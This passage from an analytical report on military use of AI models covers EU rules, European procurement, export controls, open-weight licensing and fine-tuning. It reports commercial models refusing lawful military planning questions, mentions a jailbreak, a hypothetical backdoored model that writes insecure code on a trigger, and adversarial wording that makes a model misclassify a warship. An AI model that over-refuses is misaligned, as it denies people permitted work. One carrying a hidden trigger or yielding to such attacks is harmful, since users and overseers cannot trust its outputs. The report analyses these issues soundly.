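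Suppose a defence contractor takes a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and fine-tunes the whole model on 2 billion tokens of military documents, roughly 1.5 billion words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
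| Threshold | One third of the original | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Contractor's fine-tuning | 6 × 100 billion × 2 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The contractor has used about 0.04% of the original computing power and would need more than 800 times as much training to reach the threshold. That would take about 1.7 trillion tokens, more military text than any contractor is likely to have.

If the modifier does not know how much computing power the original model took and cannot estimate it, Freshfields explains, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The model in the example is an ordinary one, so a contractor without the figure would face a limit of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a thirtieth of the limit for a contractor who knew it. The fine-tuning would still use less than a twenty-fifth of the lower limit.

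The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The threshold for becoming a provider does not apply to the original developer, whose own fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

This sensibly spares a small business that adapts a chatbot some paperwork. But it is a poor way to find dangerous changes, because it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A contractor could teach a model to stop refusing targeting requests with far less data than in the example. The exclusion would probably apply to a purely military system anyway, so the gap matters most when an adapted model returns to the civilian market. A contractor that sold its military fine-tune to a private security company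 would ordinarily not count as the model's provider, though it could still have duties for the finished product.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the defence exclusion. The Commission's text of Article 53 marks no amendments either.

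For suppliers to both civilian and military markets, the most important change is the delay of the EU AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing, border control and hiring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a software vendor's guide, gives 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses. The EU says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that sells a surveillance system to the police and the army therefore has longer before it must show that even the police version meets the high-risk standard.

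The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That would cover a civilian assistant that a French company builds on its own model, but France remains responsible for overseeing its defence ministry's use of the same technology.

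### France and Mistral

France's main supplier of language models for defence is Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023. Its government counterpart is AMIAD, the defence AI agency that the armed forces ministry created in May 2024. France put €130 million into defence AI that year and intended to double the amount by the end of its current military spending plan, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

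AMIAD and Mistral signed a first protocol on 4 March 2025. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) describes both joint research, on subjects such as robotics and models embedded in equipment, and work to turn some of Mistral's products into tools for French defence. A three-year framework agreement, whose value the ministry did not disclose, followed on 16 December 2025.

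All of France's armed services can use the armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral AI, as can public bodies such as the naval hydrographic service and the Atomic Energy Commission. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) quotes Mistral as saying its products will run on "France's own infrastructure". Mistral also said it would fine-tune models on defence data. The contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know who will own the fine-tuned weights, what tests a model must pass, or whether any of Mistral's usual terms of use still apply.

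The same framework agreement can supply models for both clerical work and robots. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, lists uses that include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit. A lawyer will normally review a draft contract before a mistake in it does any harm, but a robot may act on a mistake within seconds.

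Mistral's models are also going into Arcadia, a command system that France is building with Thales, Airbus and Safran.AI. Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, quotes General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, calling Arcadia "our response to Maven", the American system that NATO has bought. The army had already used Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France. It also has Berthier, its own language model for staff officers.

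Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson's *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (2026). France wants to offer it to other European countries but failed to win EU money for it. The bidders on the EU's shortlist include manufacturers from several countries, and Arcadia was "too typically French", according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

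The French arms procurement agency, the DGA, is reviewing its contract clauses because it wants to force suppliers to build open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Hegseth's memorandum requires open interfaces for a similar reason. Open systems let a ministry replace an unreliable model in an existing system if it has an alternative.

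Mistral lets the defence ministry decide how to use its models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). Mensch argued that the ministry has far more legitimacy to make those choices than a technology company, and that Mistral's responsibility is to choose its customers. Its customers include the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, and defence accounts for 10 to 15% of its revenue.

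This is roughly the position that the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, and France got it without a dispute. A supplier that considers the use of its model to be the customer's concern alone may fail to mention uses for which the model is unreliable. Mensch did say, however, that guardrails are fundamentally important to clients. He described them as making sure the model behaves "the way you've told it to" and does not take unreasonable actions, which is close to what NSPM-11 calls steerability.

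### Germany and Helsing

Germany's best-known route is through an integrator, Helsing, which was founded in 2021 and develops software for weapons, vehicles and military planning. Its systems have flown in drones in Ukraine, according to The Next Web (2025). In February 2025, Helsing announced a partnership with Mistral to develop "vision-language-action" models (Helsing, 2025). These models take in camera images and plain-language instructions and produce actions, such as a change of course.

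A weapons company would want such a model so that an operator could tell a drone to follow the second lorry and keep away from the village, without steering it by hand. The drone would have to recognise the lorry, understand "keep away" and turn both into movements. A civilian robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse needs much the same skills, so civilian research transfers readily. Misreading an instruction could send the drone to the wrong place, whereas the same error in a language model produces a bad paragraph.

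Mistral AI and Helsing say little about the terms of their work together. In *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), Mistral AI promises "rapid, reliable decisions in complex scenarios" and human-AI collaboration, but gives no figures for reliability. In *KI für Deutschland* (November 2025), it said that work with Helsing was speeding up. There seems to be no public information on who will own the joint models or whether either company can veto a sale to another army.

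Airbus (2026) has similarly partnered with Mistral. The partnership, which AFP says runs for five years, covers commercial aircraft and helicopters as well as defence and space, including "highly confidential" military work. A single partnership may therefore produce both a maintenance assistant for airlines, which the AI Act can cover, and a planning tool for an air force, which it does not cover.

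### The United Kingdom and JSP 936

The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so the AI Act affects British companies only when they do business there. The Ministry of Defence has its own directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which it published in November 2024. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a set of rules for the whole ministry.)

JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The ministry's AI should be centred on people, have humans clearly responsible for it, be understandable to those who use it, limit bias and harm, and be reliable. The directive applies these principles from a system's first plan to its retirement. It also requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, so that a named person is accountable for compliance.

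The UK's JSP 936 directive binds the Ministry of Defence, and applies to a model developer only if officials write its requirements into a contract. Reliability is also harder to show for a model the ministry bought than for one it built. Officials may not know what data the developer trained the model on, and an update can change the model's behaviour after they have tested it. Read strictly, JSP 936 would require them to test the model again after each update or round of fine-tuning.

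Britain buys much of this technology from American companies. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting, and Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. In December the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Google Cloud won a £400 million contract in September 2025 to provide the ministry with a "sovereign" cloud, meaning that Britain controls the data while an American company supplies the technology.

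According to Justel, Britain is also working on its own AI-enabled command system and discussing how to connect it to Maven. A French colonel told Ruitenberg that the British concept is well established but some of the technology is missing. The French army would like to sell Arcadia to its neighbours, so the colonel's assessment is not neutral.

### NATO and Maven

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The most practical is governability, which means that people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Like the British directive, the principles apply to suppliers through procurement terms, as Modulos points out. They don't set a maximum error rate.

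On 25 March 2025 NATO's procurement agency completed the purchase of Maven Smart System NATO from Palantir for the alliance's operational command. NATO said the purchase had taken only six months, but did not publish the price or the contract. It described the system as using large language models, among other kinds of AI, for intelligence, targeting and planning.

Staff began training on it in August 2025. By June 2026 it was connected to more than ten other NATO systems, according to the American colonel who runs the project.

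French officers complain that Maven does not meet NATO's own standards for connecting national networks. Palantir replies that it complies with the principles of these standards and is working towards certification. A NATO spokesman told Ruitenberg that the system allows allies to work together and that nations are free to choose others. The two sides disagree about compatibility and independence, and neither offered evidence on how often either system gets a target wrong.

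The language models used in NATO's version are not publicly known. If they come from the Pentagon's suppliers, another dispute like the one over Claude could change the model that European officers rely on, and someone would have to test the replacement. NATO could protect itself with a contract that lets it choose the model and approve each change, and it may already have one.

### What sovereign control consists of

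Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) quotes the French chief of defence staff as saying in October 2026 that France cannot rely on either China or the United States to master its data. Governments use "sovereign" for several kinds of control, and having one does not always mean having the others.

| Arrangement | Who supplies it | Where the models run | What a foreign government could still cut off |
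|---|---|---|---|
| France with Mistral | A French company | The French state's infrastructure | Chips and other imported hardware |
| Helsing with Mistral | A German and a French company | On military platforms, if the plans succeed | Chips, or one partner's cooperation |
| Britain with Palantir | An American company | Not public in detail | Updates, support and the models inside |
| NATO with Palantir | An American company | Not public in detail | Updates, support and the models inside |

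The fear of a cut-off is reasonable. In March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the US government suspended its access to commercial satellite images that Washington had been providing through the American company Maxar. A supplier can also choose to withhold a product. AFP reported in May 2026 that major European banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding security holes.

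The damage a cut-off would do depends on how the army gets the model. An army with a sealed copy, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude, would lose only updates and expert help. So an American model whose weights are stored on a French military network may be harder to cut off than a French model that the army rents over the internet.

The risk that a foreign government reads a ministry's data is separate from the risk of losing access to a model. American law can compel a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored in Europe. Army Recognition cites such laws as a reason for choosing Mistral. Running a model on a closed network that only the ministry controls removes most of the risk to data, whatever the developer's nationality.

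France, too, depends partly on American technology. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, won the contract for the defence ministry's classified AI supercomputer together with the French firm Orange, and Mistral trains its models on American chips. An American export ban would not stop the machines France already owns, but it could leave France with older models after a few years.

### Does independence make the models safer?

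A ministry that holds a model's weights has some safety advantages. It can freeze one version, test it, fine-tune it and test it again, and it can delay an update until it understands what has changed. If it rents a hosted model instead, its staff may end up using a different version from the one it tested. Holding the weights also protects against losing access to the model, which matters for safety because a command system that stops working during an operation is dangerous.

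A model behaves the same wherever its weights are stored. If it wrongly puts a hospital at the top of a list of buildings to strike, it will make that mistake on a server near Paris as well as on one in Virginia. A defence ministry that runs the model on a closed national network also has to replace the developer's filters and monitoring.

Mensch's reassurance that Mistral always deploys models "in environments where we can unplug them" is weaker for military customers. When a model runs on the ministry's own infrastructure, the ministry must notice any problem and shut the model down. AFP also reports that smaller Mistral models could go into drones and other weapons that are more effective if they can act autonomously. Autonomy lets a drone keep flying after an enemy has jammed its radio, but nobody can then reach the drone to shut it down.

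A strict preference for national suppliers also reduces choice. The Pentagon could replace Claude because several other American companies had comparable models. If Mistral's model proved unreliable at a military task, France would have few French alternatives and might be tempted to keep using it. Because the ministry wants Mistral to succeed, it would also have a reason to keep a bad test result quiet. A second European supplier would help with both problems, and so would the DGA's open architectures.

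AMIAD may well test its models thoroughly, but no test results seem to be public. Army Recognition, which strongly favours the agreement, says its success depends on security accreditation, evaluation and human checks. Britain has published rules on dependable AI and buys heavily from American firms. France has kept its models under national control, and its announced terms cover users, infrastructure and data, but not how reliable a model must be before an officer may act on its advice.

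## Can military use be controlled once a model's weights are public?

France wants its armed forces to hold the weights of the models they use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any armed force can hold them, including those the developer would never have supplied. The developer's only remaining direct means of controlling military use is the licence, which sets the legal conditions for copying and using the model.

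A licence works if the developer can discover a breach and sue the user in a court the user has to obey. An army that runs a model on a closed network gives no outward sign of doing so, and it has little to fear from a foreign company's lawsuit. The developer also cannot delete the copies, which still work even if the developer withdraws permission.

### ChatBIT and the Llama licence

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a language model for military intelligence and decision support. They built it on an early version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". When Reuters reported on the paper (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers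 develop AI model for military use*), Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it could do little else.

The Llama model had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogue records. Reports are unclear about the version. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, names Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang also name Llama 2 but give the release date of the first Llama.

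The paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers did not say how they measured performance, and "90% as capable" means little without a named test. They also did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, and the comparison is a little unfair because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training. Still, so few records would probably teach a model military vocabulary and the format of a staff answer without adding much new ability.

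ChatBIT is therefore good evidence only that the licence did not stop military researchers from using Llama, not that Llama made the PLA stronger. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which the United States has designated as tied to the PLA, also described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Outsiders know about both projects only because the researchers published papers on them.

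Days after the ChatBIT report, Meta opened Llama to American military contractors, and it later extended the permission to US allies. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the contractors could now do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission. Meta's earlier ban on military use had mainly restrained the armed forces it later agreed to supply, because an American company that built a defence product on Llama against Meta's terms could expect to be taken to court.

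Licence terms also get lost as developers build on each other's models. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 wanted to run "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1. The laboratory therefore probably wanted a model derived from Llama, and it would never have had to deal with Meta to get it.

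### Export controls on weights

A government can try to stop weights from leaving the country. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, more than thirty times the computation used to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the European example.

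The rule left out every open-weight model. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they were above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The second exemption is sensible, because there is no point in guarding a model if a foreign army can download a better one. But it meant that each strong open release would leave fewer closed models under control.

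The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. For the next year, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

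Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the government's legal ground as an unacceptable risk that the models would be diverted to a "military-intelligence end use" in countries such as China and Russia. The immediate cause was a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that a tester had demonstrated on Fable 5, and which the administration thought could help someone build a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. S&P Global quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defending the decision in Congress as resting on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

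The restriction's legal basis is uncertain. The weights never left Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The government later lifted the restriction in another letter to Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a law firm's analysis, points out that this letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls.

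Whatever its legal merits, the order worked at once because Anthropic ran the models. If Anthropic had published the weights a day earlier, the same order would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, that means acting before publication. The January 2025 rule would not have done this, because it exempted a model as soon as its developer published it.

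### Do chip controls reach the PLA?

Chips are easier to control than weights because chips can't be downloaded. In their study of PLA purchasing requests, McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA in two ways. Chinese companies use the chips to train models that the PLA then adopts, and PLA units try to obtain the chips themselves.

The researchers found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025, for example, a unit wanted a server with Nvidia H20 chips to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier, another unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, and the supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Renting computing power would let the unit use controlled chips without owning them.

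Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. He had a financial interest in the matter because Nvidia earns money from sales to China. The procurement documents show that some PLA units were willing to rely on American chips, but not that the units received any or that Chinese chips would have been inadequate. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot estimate the scale of the PLA's use, and note that many requests specify domestic technology.

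Huang's reply also does not address the other half of their argument. If civilian labs develop China's best models on American chips and the PLA adopts those models, chip controls can slow the PLA even if it never buys an American chip.

Chip controls limit the training of models much more effectively than their use. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving a large headquarters would take more chips, but DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia chips to train its V3 model. A government that limits the supply of chips may delay the next model, but it can hardly prevent an army from running one that is already public. The controls also cause no delay if an American developer publishes a model better than anything China can train, because the PLA can download it.

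The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips. In December 2025 the administration opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is considerably more advanced than the H20 it had approved that summer. Congress meanwhile dropped a proposal to give American buyers priority for such chips. BIS then tightened the rules on remote access. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the loophole, which had let Chinese companies use advanced chips abroad that they could not import.

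The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It is too early to judge whether the rule works.

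### Lists of firms and bans on buying

The United States also keeps lists of foreign firms that it considers a security risk. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the threat of listing to discourage help with military AI. When it rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance warning that it could list firms that train certain models for Chinese companies, even if those firms had committed no export violation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

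A listed firm can lose access to chips, investors and foreign customers, but it can still download models, as the AVIC researchers' use of Llama 2 shows. It can also publish its own. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but Zhipu has continued to release open-weight models, and McFaul and Bresnick report that it is training models on Huawei's chips.

A government has much more power over what its own armed forces buy. Congress used that power in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI models from DeepSeek and from companies linked to its funder, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Section 6604 requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their national security systems.

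Commentators disagree about how far section 1532 goes beyond DeepSeek. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* describes it as a general ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, says the Secretary of Defense only has to consider issuing guidance against other AI from adversary nations or from companies that support the Chinese military. A contractor using Alibaba's Qwen would be breaking the law on WilmerHale's reading, but on Kraus's it could use the model until such guidance was issued.

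The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, evaluation or counterterrorism. The evaluation exception is useful because the Pentagon needs to know what the PLA's models can do, and running them is the easiest way to find out.

The case for a ban is strongest for DeepSeek's app, which sends whatever an officer types to the company's servers. A copy of the weights on a sealed American network sends nothing to China, but the developer may have trained the model to behave badly in rare situations, for example by writing insecure code when a prompt mentions a particular weapon. Testers could easily miss that, so a cautious buyer may reasonably avoid the model altogether.

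Such a ban is harder to enforce against weights than against an app. With so many derivatives of Chinese models in circulation, an integrator might build on a renamed one without knowing where it came from. The Pentagon would need a record of which models each model was derived from, and would have to rely on suppliers to keep it honestly.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls, which would add 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry is acting partly to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

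China's Ministry of Commerce explained in a question-and-answer text how the draft revision of its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export would treat different kinds of export. The state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, published the text as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also covers the items on national defence and sensitive data.

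| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the developer files |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | No control |
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
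| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence needed |
| Exports AI agents that serve national defence, or core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, and it is unclear whether Beijing has since finalised the text.

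The draft covers only exports, so it would not limit the PLA's use of civilian models. Foreign armies could also still download most Chinese open-weight models. The main change for open releases is that developers would have to notify the ministry by filing before each one. That could matter later, because the government could then restrict releases just by ending automatic approval. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

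The categories will be difficult to apply to general-purpose models. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven malware and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A strong general model may be able to do both, although its developer trained it mainly to write ordinary software. Many future open releases could need a real licence if officials classify models by what they can do, but classifying them by purpose will leave out much of the technology that worries officials.

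### Should armed forces want open weights?

An army that uses an open-weight model does not depend on a supplier's permission. The June 2026 order cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a dispute that involved almost none of them. An allied headquarters that relied on either model through Anthropic's servers would have suddenly lost access. With its own copy of an open model, the headquarters could have kept working, even on a ship or in a bunker without an internet connection.

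Holding the weights also lets an army's engineers inspect a model in more ways. Besides testing a fixed version, they can measure what happens inside the model as it answers and have several outside laboratories repeat the work. They still can't read the weights like source code, so inspection makes good testing easier but doesn't replace it. An army can get most of these benefits by licensing a sealed copy of a closed model, if the supplier grants full access to the weights. With open weights, the army doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier and can share the model with allies who have not bought it.

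An army that uses a public model gives up the supplier's oversight. Nobody outside the army will notice if an officer uses the model to select targets it was never tested on. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it doesn't know which armies need them and cannot make anyone install them. The developer may also never hear about failures the army experiences, so the next version may repeat them.

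A company that supplies an army with a sealed copy of a model sees no more of how the army uses it than a developer of open weights would. But the supplier can discuss the model's limits with the army and decide what to train into the next version. A developer of open weights can offer the same help only to armies that identify themselves and ask for it.

Publication also gives an enemy the same model to study. If a navy uses a well-known open model to sort reports of approaching ships, an opponent can run its own copy and try thousands of wordings until one makes the model classify a warship as a ferry. An attack that works on the original may still work after the navy fine-tunes its copy. An opponent may also be able to rent the civilian version of a closed model, but the supplier can limit or cut off that access.

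For unclassified translation or drafting, these risks are modest, and an open model may well be the best choice. For targeting, an army would need its own people to do the testing, monitoring and correction that a supplier might otherwise help with. Developers are trying to make weights that resist alteration, which would preserve some safeguards after release.

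## How is a civilian model changed for military work?

An army that holds a model's weights can retrain it, but much military adaptation does not change the weights. Engineers can instead write instructions for the model, connect it to tools, or let it search military documents. To change the weights, they can train the model further on military text, examples of good answers, or scores for its answers.

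### From instructions to retraining

The shallowest change is to add standing instructions, which the software around the model attaches to every question. These might require the model to use the army's abbreviations and cite the reports behind each answer. Engineers can also give the model tools, such as access to a fuel database or a program that plots routes. An administrator can undo either change in minutes.

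The tools connected to a model can make more difference than the choice of model. In September 2026 a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate. The official blamed missing connections, such as GenAI.mil's lack of access to an email inbox, rather than the models.

Retrieval gives the model documents to work from. When a user asks a question, the software searches a library and sends the relevant passages to the model along with the question. EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for military laptops and phones, sells a version that works without a network connection. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues at the company describe it in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). A soldier selects a document, asks about it and gets an answer with links to the passages used. If the army revises a manual, someone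 replaces the file and the answers change the same day. But if the search finds the manual for the wrong vehicle, the answer may be wrong even though it reads well.

Continued training changes the model's weights. The model predicts each next word in a large body of military text, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, as in the original training. The model learns vocabulary and facts this way, such as what an abbreviation means in an artillery unit. These facts are hard to remove, and users may be able to extract secret passages from a model trained on them. An army therefore has to guard the new weights as closely as the reports used to train them.

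Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers, instead of plain text, so that it becomes more likely to answer in the same way. EdgeRunner used 1.6 million such examples, which language models generated from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about it, and a third corrected or discarded the weak ones. This is much cheaper than paying officers to write examples, but any mistake that the third model misses goes into the training data.

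In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, such as planning a brigade's move. Its weakness is that the model learns whatever earns a high score, so if the officers scoring the plans prefer confident ones, the model will learn to sound confident.

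### Low-rank adapters

A model's weights sit mostly in large grids of numbers called matrices. One matrix might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about 67 million numbers, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. Retraining them all takes a lot of expensive hardware. A common shortcut is a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

W' = W + BA

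Here B is a tall, narrow matrix with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A is a short, wide one with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying them produces a correction for every number in W, but engineers have to train only the numbers in B and A:

(8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144

This is 0.4% of the 67 million numbers in W. Using so few numbers restricts the correction, because every row of it has to be a mixture of the same 16 rows (16 is the "rank"). Adapters therefore tend to be better at changing a model's style or habits than at teaching it a large body of new facts.

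An army can keep one civilian model and switch between adapters, such as one for medics and one for planners. It can also store a classified adapter separately from an unclassified model. The amount of training is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's behaviour, which is also a problem with the EU's computing threshold for modifiers.

### Why models refuse lawful questions

Developers train civilian models to decline questions about bomb-making, attack planning and terrorist methods, because some people who ask mean harm. Soldiers ask similar questions for lawful reasons. A bomb-disposal officer needs to know how insurgents set off roadside bombs, and a planner may have to choose a weapon that will destroy a bunker but spare the clinic next door. The model has only the text of the request and cannot check who sent it.

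Scale AI, which supplies training data and builds AI systems for the Pentagon, tried commercial models with military users. The models kept refusing questions about war planning even after the company had set them up for approved officials on classified networks. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said that an officer who asks for help in an exercise and is advised to seek a diplomatic solution would "slam the laptop closed" (DefenseScoop, *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, 2024).

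Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 to create Defense Llama, which it announced in November 2024. The training material included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy on armed conflict and AI ethics, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024). Tadross said the company used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning to give the model the tone of an intelligence report instead of a social media post.

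In a demonstration for DefenseScoop, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and an unnamed commercial model, including which munition a planner should use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. The commercial model returned an apology instead of an answer, while Defense Llama's response covered the hardness of the target, the distance to civilians and the time available. Defense Llama also described the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, which the commercial model refused to do.

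Scale AI chose these questions, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often Defense Llama answers and no evidence that its answers are right. The company's announcement doesn't include a refusal rate, test results or the amount of training data, and Tadross would not name the networks or units involved. One of the company's advertisements showed an answer about how to blow up a building, and The Intercept (2024) reported criticism of that answer. Scale AI replied that its marketing was not meant to represent the product's capabilities accurately.

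In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale AI a $500 million agreement for sifting data and supporting decisions, five times the size of the previous one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). It is unclear how much of the agreement involves Defense Llama.

### How often do models refuse?

A model's refusal rate is the share of all requests that it declines, while its over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it declines. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 1,000 requests, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful. If the model declines 180 of the lawful requests and 90 of the unlawful ones, its refusal rate is 27% and its over-refusal rate is 20%. A responsible commander would want the model to decline fewer lawful requests without declining fewer unlawful ones.

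*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public measurements of how often models refuse military questions. US Army veterans, led by someone with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. They also used language models to write 1,500 variations of them.

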